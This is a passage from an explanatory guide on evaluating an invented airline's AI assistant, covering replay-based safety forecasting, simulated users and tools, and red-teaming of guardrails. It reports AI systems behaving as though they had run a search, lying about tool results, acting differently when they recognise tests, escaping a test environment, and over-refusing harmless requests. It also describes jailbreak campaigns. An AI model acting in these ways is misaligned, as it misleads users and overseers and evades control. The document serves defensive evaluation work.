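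But the 2% depends on which emails the simulated passengers paste in and how they word their questions. To correct for that, the airline would need the probability that a real passenger would write each message. The simulator can supply only the probability that a simulated passenger would write it, and the studies of simulated users show that the two can be quite different. The errors also multiply across messages, so if each message's probability is twice what it should be, a conversation with six passenger messages gets 2⁶ = 64 times the weight it should.

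Importance sampling does work for the narrower question of how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed message. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. Both models calculate the probabilities of their own replies, so nobody has to guess p or q. The researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

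Such rare replies are worth measuring. Llama 3.1 8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took its most predictable reply, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 random tries. But the method doesn't measure how often users will send a given message, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. The airline also can't alter the activations of a model it rents.

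Testers can avoid the problem of unknown inputs by choosing the input distribution themselves. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling on test questions with parameters drawn from a specified distribution. Its estimates apply only to that distribution, which may be very different from what users ask. The airline still needs real conversations to estimate its violation rate.

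### Simulated tools

Testing an agent requires simulated tools as well as simulated users, because a test should not have real effects, such as paying out refunds. Programmers can write a stand-in for each tool, but this is slow. In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), a language model simulates the tools instead. The model generates a suitable result from the tool's description and the agent's request, so testers can try dangerous situations without building the tools first.

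Snowglobe does much the same. The model that plays the customer also answers the agent's tool calls, because it already has the details of that customer's situation. The results have to be in the right format and consistent with each other. If the agent looks up a booking twice, for example, it should get the same details unless someone has changed the booking in between. An implausible result may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

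*EnvSimBench* (2026) criticises earlier work on simulated tools for not defining or measuring how closely the simulations match real tools. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded uses of the real ones. A simulator that had only the tools' documentation reached an F1 score of 53.3%, and it often rejected valid requests because it applied restrictions that the real tools don't have. If the airline's simulated refund system required a passport number that the real one does not need, a good assistant would appear to fail.

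A simulated tool that works too well can hide failures. The simulated payment system has to be slow in some tests, or the double refund will never appear. Even then, the test shows only that the assistant sends a second request, not whether the real system would pay it. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not test the bank's systems, including their delays and side effects. The airline therefore also needs to test its limit on total refunds with a copy of the payment system that cannot move money.

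Developers should isolate such tests from live systems and the open internet, because agents can escape a weakly isolated test environment. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident.

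## Replaying past conversations to forecast behaviour after release

Replay means running a new model or guardrail on recorded conversations. In a random sample of these recordings, each request appears about as often as real passengers make it, which simulated passengers can't guarantee even if their messages are realistic. The fictional airline can start with its 50,000 old chats between passengers and staff, then switch to the assistant's own conversations after launch.

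In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a replay method that forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method and compare its forecasts with what happened after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
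2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Use software to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each kind, and count. If the judge flags 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

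The airline could take a passenger's request for a bereavement refund, delete the reply she received, and have a new model answer her. The replay stops there because her next message responded to the old reply. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but this brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

The judge's instructions have to stay fixed because a change in the judge can look like a change in the model. Changes elsewhere in the process cause similar problems. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation software too much in the meantime.

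### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The sample left out enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results may not hold for them.

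The researchers compared the method with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the other, they assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding those three cases narrows the gap to 9 of 10 for Deployment Simulation and 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts.

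Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 like a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about 5. Calculated from the rates in the paper, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, and simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates would have given about 0.87.

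In the formal test for GPT-5.4, the simulation was likewise no more accurate overall than assuming unchanged rates, although it did better in 11 of 20 categories. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The 8 of 11 result makes the method look more useful than it is, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

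Williams and colleagues took some care to make the test fair. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They revised them in April after making the simulation more realistic, when the model was already in use but they had not yet looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against, which made their method look worse.

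The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have given a more accurate forecast.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the search for new failures works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the software found it when the researchers later searched simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. But this was a single, fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how many other new failures such a search would catch.

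Checking forecasts after release also can't reveal a biased judge. If the airline's judge misses half of all wrong deadlines, it will do so in both the replay and live traffic, so the forecast will match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate. The airline therefore still needs people to label some of the conversations.

### Tracing errors to the test environment

A forecast can fail because users ask different things after release, or because the test environment differs from the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live conversations. This kept users' questions the same, so any difference between the simulated and live rates had to come from the environment or from chance.

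Suppose the airline forecasts 50 fare errors per 100,000 conversations for a new model, and 100 occur. It then replays the model on the new conversations and counts 40 errors.

| Comparison | Rates per 100,000 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the environment | 40 in replay, 100 live, same conversations | 2.5 times too low |
| Effect of different openings | 50 on old openings, 40 on new ones | 1.25 times too high |
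| Whole forecast | 50 forecast, 100 live | 2 times too low |

The two errors partly cancel (2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2), so the error from the environment is larger than the overall error. The airline should check the environment first, perhaps for a document search that works differently in the test.

OpenAI's largest errors also came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since corrected this difference. In July 2026 OpenAI put the median error from the environment at a factor of 1.2.

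OpenAI now also compares one simulation with another. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran both the new model and GPT-5.5 on past GPT-5.5 conversations, so that flaws in the simulated environment would affect both. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The airline can make the same comparison whenever it changes models. However, the flaws won't cancel out if they affect one model more than the other, as a broken search tool would if one model searched more often.

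The choice of recordings had a smaller but not negligible effect. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues concluded that the most recent conversations probably give better forecasts, although a longer period covers more seasons. If an airline replayed only conversations from June, for example, few would involve passengers stranded by snow.

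### Models that recognise tests

Replay also has the advantage over invented test cases of looking like real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects somebody to check, or worse because it expects no real consequences. In either case, the results are weak evidence of how it treats real users.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways. They showed whole conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real or a test. They also searched the reasoning the model wrote before answering, first for statements that it was in an alignment test (roughly, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), and then for any reasoning about how others were overseeing or grading it.

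| Source of conversations | Detector labelled it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The detector's figure was between 98.9% and 100% for every group of conventional tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

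The last two measures count only what a model writes, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes of internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models examined.

Replay can also leave traces of the model that took part in the original conversation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) had 12 models judge whether conversations were tests. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one experiment, all six judging models rated real conversations with Claude models as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with another model did not remove the difference.

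This matters if the airline switches suppliers, because the new model would have to continue conversations full of another model's replies. The old staff chats have a similar problem, since a person wrote the earlier answers. Replaying only passengers' first messages avoids this problem but misses errors that occur later in a conversation.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect, and another in which only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance above 1%. OpenAI says that awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. The airline's test for wrong deadlines is probably less vulnerable than a test for deception, since a model that has misread a fare rule will usually misread it in a test too.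 Even so, replaying real messages is an easy way to reduce the risk.

### Replaying conversations that use tools

Tools make replay harder because their results depend on the state of the outside world. Suppose a passenger asked an airline's assistant for a refund in March and received it. If the airline replays her message in May with a live booking system, the system will show that she has already been refunded.

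OpenAI's answer is again to have a language model imitate the tools, but with much more information than the simulated tools described earlier. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could use:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result if the new model made the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
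- a database of past requests to tools and the results
- read-only access to online services

The researchers then showed another model pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation therefore looked real to one model, after eight rounds in which software agents improved the instructions for both the simulator and the model judging it, but some simulated results could still be incorrect. The original session also helps less when the new model takes a very different path.

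OpenAI has since compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour, though OpenAI still lists as a limitation of its alignment results that models can recognise tests.

The copied code suggests the most useful lesson for the airline, which is to save the booking and the fare page as they were when the passenger wrote. Otherwise, a judge using today's fare page could mark an answer wrong even though it was right under March's rules.

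### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private traffic, and a company launching its first assistant has none of its own. Both can instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

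*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. WildChat conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its real-world rate, although people wrote them before that behaviour existed. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. WildChat has few examples of tool use or longer tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

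Public conversations can also help show how often a model will refuse ordinary users. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that failed to help with 18.5% of harmless requests in a test about sensitive topics. The model refused or redirected only 3.4% of 100,000 WildChat prompts, and some of those refusals may have been justified. A test full of borderline cases is useful for finding wrongful refusals, but it greatly overstates how often ordinary users will encounter them.

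WildChat won't help the airline much, because few of its users ask about this airline's fares. The airline's own past chats are a better substitute, even though the passengers were writing to a person.

### Replaying a guardrail

After launch, the airline can use recordings to compare a new guardrail with the current one. If only the guardrail changes, nobody has to regenerate any replies. The new guardrail receives exactly the messages and drafts that it would have received on the day, so its first decision in each conversation is the one it would have made. (A judge that gives varying answers needs several runs.)

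A replay provides some information without any labelling. It would show, before any passenger noticed, that a guardrail at the airline's limits would stop 10,890 conversations a month. To compare the new guardrail with the current one, staff need to read only the conversations on which the two disagree. Where the guardrails agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those conversations do not affect which makes fewer mistakes.

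The recordings must include the drafts that the current guardrail blocked. That guardrail caught 900 of the month's 1,000 violations, so if the airline kept only what passengers saw, the recordings would contain only the 100 that it missed. A copy of the guardrail would miss all 100 and appear to have a miss rate of 100%. A different guardrail that caught half of them would look far better, even if it would have let through most of the other 900.

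A more basic problem is that once the new guardrail blocks a reply, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. In one recording, the assistant tells a passenger that she can claim within 90 days. She thanks it and asks where to apply, and it repeats the deadline. The new guardrail blocks the first of these replies. In real use, the passenger would then have gone to an employee, so her thanks and the second error would never have happened. If the test continues through the recording, it counts two caught violations when there would have been only one. The airline should count only the first block in each conversation.

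Vehicle engineers face the same problem when they replay recorded drives. A recording is a good test of whether new software detects a pedestrian in a given camera image, because the image doesn't depend on what the software does next. But if the new software brakes a second earlier than the original car did, the recorded driver behind keeps to the old path and can run into the simulated car. A real driver would have slowed down too and might have avoided the collision. Replay can also hide a mistake, because a recorded driver who braked to let the original car merge will still brake even if the new software never signals.

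Engineers can replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones that react, and the airline can similarly let a simulated passenger take over after the first block. However, simulated users are least reliable in how they respond to refusals.

Passengers' reactions to the guardrail can change the result in ways a replay can't reveal. Suppose a fifth of the 900 passengers whose conversations the guardrail rightly stopped open a new chat and reword the question instead of waiting for an employee. If the assistant makes the same mistake in all 180 new chats and the guardrail misses 10% of them, another 18 violations get through. At $800 each, they cost the airline $14,400 a month.

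*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI used replay to test safeguards on a model that works alone for long periods. The company had paused internal use of the model after it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. Staff then reconstructed a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved and ran the model through them again with new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The model did not always repeat its original behaviour, so a run without an incident did not necessarily mean a safeguard had worked. Recordings of known failures also cannot be used to measure wrongful blocks, so the airline needs a random sample of ordinary conversations for that.

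### What recordings leave out

A replay shows only how a system handles situations that have already occurred. If the airline adds group bookings next month, it will have no recordings of passengers asking the assistant to change one, and must rely on simulated passengers until real ones use the feature. If it opens routes to Brazil, far more passengers may write in Portuguese, and the airline can give more weight to the few Portuguese recordings it has. A more capable assistant may also change what existing passengers ask for. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from fairly similar models and do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

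Replays can also miss very rare events. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Without its restriction on the booking tool, the airline's assistant would reveal another passenger's booking about ten times in a million conversations. A replay of 100,000 would contain one such case on average, but would have a 37% chance of containing none.

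The recordings also don't show how attackers will respond to the new guardrail. Any attackers in the recordings chose their wording to get past the old one, and they will try something else once the airline replaces it.

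## Red-teaming the guardrail

Some people will write to the invented airline's assistant only to break it. One may want a refund the airline doesn't owe. Another may try to get a false fare promise in writing and then use the Air Canada ruling to make the airline honour it. These people change their next message after each refusal, so recordings and simulated passengers are a poor guide to what they will do. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and try to make the system fail.

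Companies use the term "red-teaming" loosely. Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed industry practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company can avoid some of this by writing down, before testing starts, what the testers will attack and what counts as a success.

### Planning a campaign

The airline's plan fits in a short table:

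| Decision | The airline's choice |
|---|---|
| Harm | Refunds it does not owe, false fare promises, access to other passengers' bookings |
| Testers | Three security testers and two former call-centre employees |
| Access | The written policy, the guardrail's score for every message, and a copy of the application that cannot move money |
| Time | 40 hours each, 200 in total |
| Success | The same attack works in at least three of five new conversations |
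| Pay | A day rate, plus $500 to $5,000 for each new finding, depending on severity |

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start from the harm an attack could do and work backwards to the ways of causing it. Testers who start from a favourite technique are less likely to find problems that matter in real use.

Showing testers the guardrail's scores makes up for some of the time they lack. The airline's testers have one week each, while real attackers, who won't see the scores, can keep trying for months. Anthropic gave testers from the US and British governments direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. It also found that long collaborations uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations did.

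The definition of success has to allow for chance, because a model that refuses a message once may comply the next time. It also has to be clear to the testers. Anthropic found that sample questions with marking rules improved the reports it received.

Payment affects what testers look for. If the airline paid the same amount for every finding, testers would earn the most by submitting many minor ones. Answering the reports also takes staff, which is why Anthropic (2025) limited one of its bounty programmes to invited testers.

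### Microsoft's experience

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple, hand-written attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. The optimised attacks usually need full access to the model, which few commercial products provide. An airline can therefore learn a lot from testers who know its business, even if they have no background in machine learning.

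The Microsoft team also attacks whole applications, including the parts that don't involve AI. In one video-processing product, it found a serious flaw in an outdated piece of video software, which a team testing only the model would have missed. The product's developers updated the software and cut it off from the network. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes let attacks through during the development of Anthropic's guardrail against weapons questions.

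Microsoft's testers play ordinary users as well as attackers, including people in distress, because a product can harm someone who never tried to misuse it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful output is probably worse when it reaches such a user than when it reaches someone who worked to extract it. The airline's former call-centre employees could play a bereaved passenger who misunderstands the rules and keeps asking.

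Software helps the team generate variations of an attack and repeat each one often enough to estimate how frequently it works. People still choose which harms to test for, and specialists judge answers in fields such as medicine. After each round, the developers fix what the testers found, and the testers try again. These lessons come from one company's experience with its own products. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not compare those products with ones that skipped red-teaming, so the paper can't show how much red-teaming improved safety.

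### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates strength

The quickest security test is to run the guardrail on a saved collection of attacks. Suppose the airline has 200 and the guardrail stops 190, so 5% succeed. That rate understates the risk from an attacker who can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 99.4% after 100. An attacker who learns from the refusals will usually need fewer attempts.

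Developers also patch the guardrail against the attacks in the collection, so its score can improve while new attacks work as well as before. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that existing collections are so limited that developers can easily fit a defence to them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites research on defences that let almost nothing through in fixed tests but failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them.

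A fixed set is still useful for comparing versions. If the guardrail stopped 190 of the 200 attacks last week and stops 150 today, something has broken.

### People and programs as attackers

Both people and software can adapt their attacks, but people seemed to be better at it in 2025. On selected tasks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers succeeded every time as a group, with a task counted as broken if any one of them broke it.

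A year later, Anthropic reported the opposite about its own guardrails, with an automated red-teamer outperforming people. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the red-teamer, Anvil, which is built on Claude. In one bounty programme, people spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours attacking a classifier for biological risks, and found a severe break for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In 24 comparisons with human testers on biological risks, Anvil found a more severe break in 23 and tied in the other. It did this within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). In a separate test, Anvil needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, whereas human experts needed about 102,200.

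Anthropic built both the attacker and the guardrails, and the request counts leave out the computing Anvil used to plan each request. Even so, the results make a clean record against human testers less reassuring than it was in 2025, because attackers may soon have tools like Anvil.

The airline can use all three methods at different times. It can run the fixed set after every change, since this takes minutes, and run an automated attacker whenever the guardrail or model changes. Human testers are most useful before launch and when the assistant is given a new ability, such as changing group bookings, because somebody first has to work out what could go wrong.

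### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one guardrail, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers start from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They then use Claude to generate training examples from the list. The main worry is a universal jailbreak, a single attack strategy that works on many forbidden questions.

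Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Over two months, 183 testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. No one found a single strategy that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and a guardrail is harder to break when it blocks too much.

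The developers made a less restrictive version and tested it on a fixed set of 10,000 generated attacks. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. They then invited the public to attack this version for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

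The 339 people who got past at least one question had together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, not much more than the prototype's testers had spent. The low success rate on the fixed set did not indicate how soon somebody would break the system.

Anthropic points out that real attackers would have found it harder to succeed. Participants could use an automatic grader to check immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed the flaws. The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and a corrected rerun would have changed 0.26% of all results. That share is small, but only four people succeeded, so one wrong grade near the end could have changed the outcome.

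### The January 2026 version

The first version judged requests and replies separately, so it could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that reads each reply along with the request. This made the guardrail about 50% more expensive to run, so they added a cheaper classifier that screens everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a probe does the screening and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The final decision uses a weighted average of both scores. This version costs 3.5% as much to run as the first.

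A fair comparison of these systems has to keep the rate of wrongful blocks roughly constant. For the earlier systems and the experiments with probes, the researchers set thresholds at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat's ordinary conversations. They then offered testers a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. An attack counted as a serious finding if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

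| System | Serious findings | Queries | Findings per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

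Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one serious finding took 30 hours, and nobody found an attack that got all eight questions answered in the required detail.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic also ran the final version in shadow mode, recording its decisions on live traffic without acting on them. The guardrail flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Almost all traffic that month was presumably harmless, so the false-block rate can't have been much above 0.05%. This test doesn't measure the miss rate, because nobody knows how many attacks the guardrail failed to flag.

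Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for the 2025 version. In the table, however, the rebuilt first design refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the drop from that design is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one, which improves on them most clearly in cost.

At the airline's volume, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean 500 blocked conversations a month, compared with 10,890 for its own guardrail. But the airline should not expect to match Anthropic's figure, because a false fare rule can look almost exactly like a true one, whereas questions about nerve agents look very different from ordinary conversation.

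### How sure the comparison is

The final version's rate of serious findings is about a quarter of the first design's, but it rests on a single finding. If findings occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

chance of k findings = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Here λ is the number one would expect on average. For 13 findings, the 95% interval for λ runs from 6.9 to 22.2. At the lower end, 13 or more findings would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, 13 or fewer would. For one finding, the interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing by 695 and 198 thousand queries gives these rates per thousand:

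- First design: 0.010 to 0.032
- Final version: 0.0001 to 0.028

The intervals overlap from 0.010 to 0.028, so both systems could have the same underlying rate. A direct test is better, because intervals can overlap even when a difference is real. The final version received 22% of the two systems' combined queries. If the rates were equal, it would have about three of the 14 findings on average, and one or none about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

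The evidence for reading requests and replies together is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do this had a combined 8 findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design. If the underlying rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Even these calculations understate the uncertainty. One skilled tester may account for several findings, which would make them less independent than the formula assumes. The campaigns also differed in the model they protected, the pay and the questions, and four of the questions changed midway. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to compare such safeguards.

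The number of queries is a poor measure of effort. Testers sent the final version about 114 queries an hour, so some probably used software to send them. Sending 10,000 trivial variations of a failed attack lowers the rate of findings per query without making the guardrail stronger.

### What finding nothing shows

Suppose the airline's five testers finish their 200 hours without a serious finding. If the guardrail has a flaw that would take them 100 hours to find on average, and their chance of finding it is the same every hour, they would miss it 14% of the time (e⁻²). If they are less skilled and would need 1,000 hours on average, they would miss it 82% of the time (e^(−0.2)). In the first case, finding nothing is fairly good evidence that no such flaw exists, but in the second, the airline learns very little from it.

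Bounty testers sent 569,000 queries to Anthropic's two-classifier system without finding an attack that answered all eight questions in the required detail. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

It is safer to assume that a guardrail can be broken and to measure how much work that takes. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed on some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A pass-or-fail test would not have shown that improvement.

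The airline should report that five testers with access to the guardrail's scores found no serious break in 200 hours, and give the testers' experience and pay, rather than say that the guardrail "passed red-teaming". Outsiders may still break it soon after launch. Anthropic said it had tested its Fable 5 model extensively, inside and outside the company, but SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards shortly after release.

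### From findings to regression tests

When testers report a problem, staff reproduce it and merge duplicate reports, then decide what to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for attacks that get a model to help with hacking. It adds up scores for how far the attack takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it.

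The airline can use most of this. An attack that makes the assistant reveal the public fare rules scores 0, because it gives the attacker nothing new. An attack that extracts $150 from any booking and that anyone could copy in a minute should score near the top of the scale.

The fix should remove the cause where possible. For example, if a tester gets the same refund paid twice, a limit on total refunds per booking stops every version of the attack. When a tester gets the application to make a false promise about a fare, blocking the exact message stops only that message, so staff should write variations of it, use some to improve the guardrail and hold back the rest to test the fix. They should also test harmless messages that resemble the attack, to check whether the new rule blocks ordinary passengers.

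Lowering the threshold is a quick way to stop an attack, but it makes the guardrail block more of everything, including harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately did this for Fable 5, accepting that it would block many harmless security questions in order to catch more dangerous ones. At the airline, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would have tripled the false-block rate in the first trial, a large increase to accept for fixing one attack.

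After developers fix the fault that an attack exposed, they add the attack to the regression tests, which they rerun after every change to check that old faults have not returned. They should run each test several times. The regression tests are also a static set, so they have the same limits as other static test sets.

People outside the airline will also find flaws in the guardrail. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who break AI models lack a safe and reliable way to tell the developers. The airline can at least publish an address for reports and promise not to take legal action against people who report in good faith.

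### Why security is a closer model than driving

Failure rates from ordinary traffic are useful for predicting honest mistakes but nearly useless for predicting attacks, because attackers search for a guardrail's weaknesses. If a car mishandles one drive in a million because of an unusual pattern of ice, the rate will stay about the same until the roads, the weather or the software changes. A guardrail's one-in-a-million failure, however, can become an everyday event within hours if somebody posts it online.

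Bullwinkel and colleagues adopt the usual goal of computer security, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared what an attacker would have had to spend in July 2026 to reliably get help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks from each of four models. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

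An airline has less to lose than a weapons target, but the same calculation applies. If an attack costs $300 to find and yields $150 per booking, the person who found it makes a profit from the third booking, while anyone who reads about the attack online profits from their first booking. Better classifiers make attacks more expensive to find, but the airline can't know by how much. A daily limit on the total that the assistant may refund without staff approval is easier to rely on, because it caps the loss even from attacks that testers missed.

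## Judging whether the evidence is enough to release

The invented airline has results from trials, simulations and replays, and its red-teamers have spent 200 hours without finding a serious break. Its managers now have to decide whether to let passengers use the assistant. They can use statistics to work out how strong a claim a given number of tests supports. Tests alone often can't support a strong enough claim, so engineers combine the results with other evidence in a written argument called a safety case.

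### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the airline checks n conversations and finds no violation. The true violation rate, p, may still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

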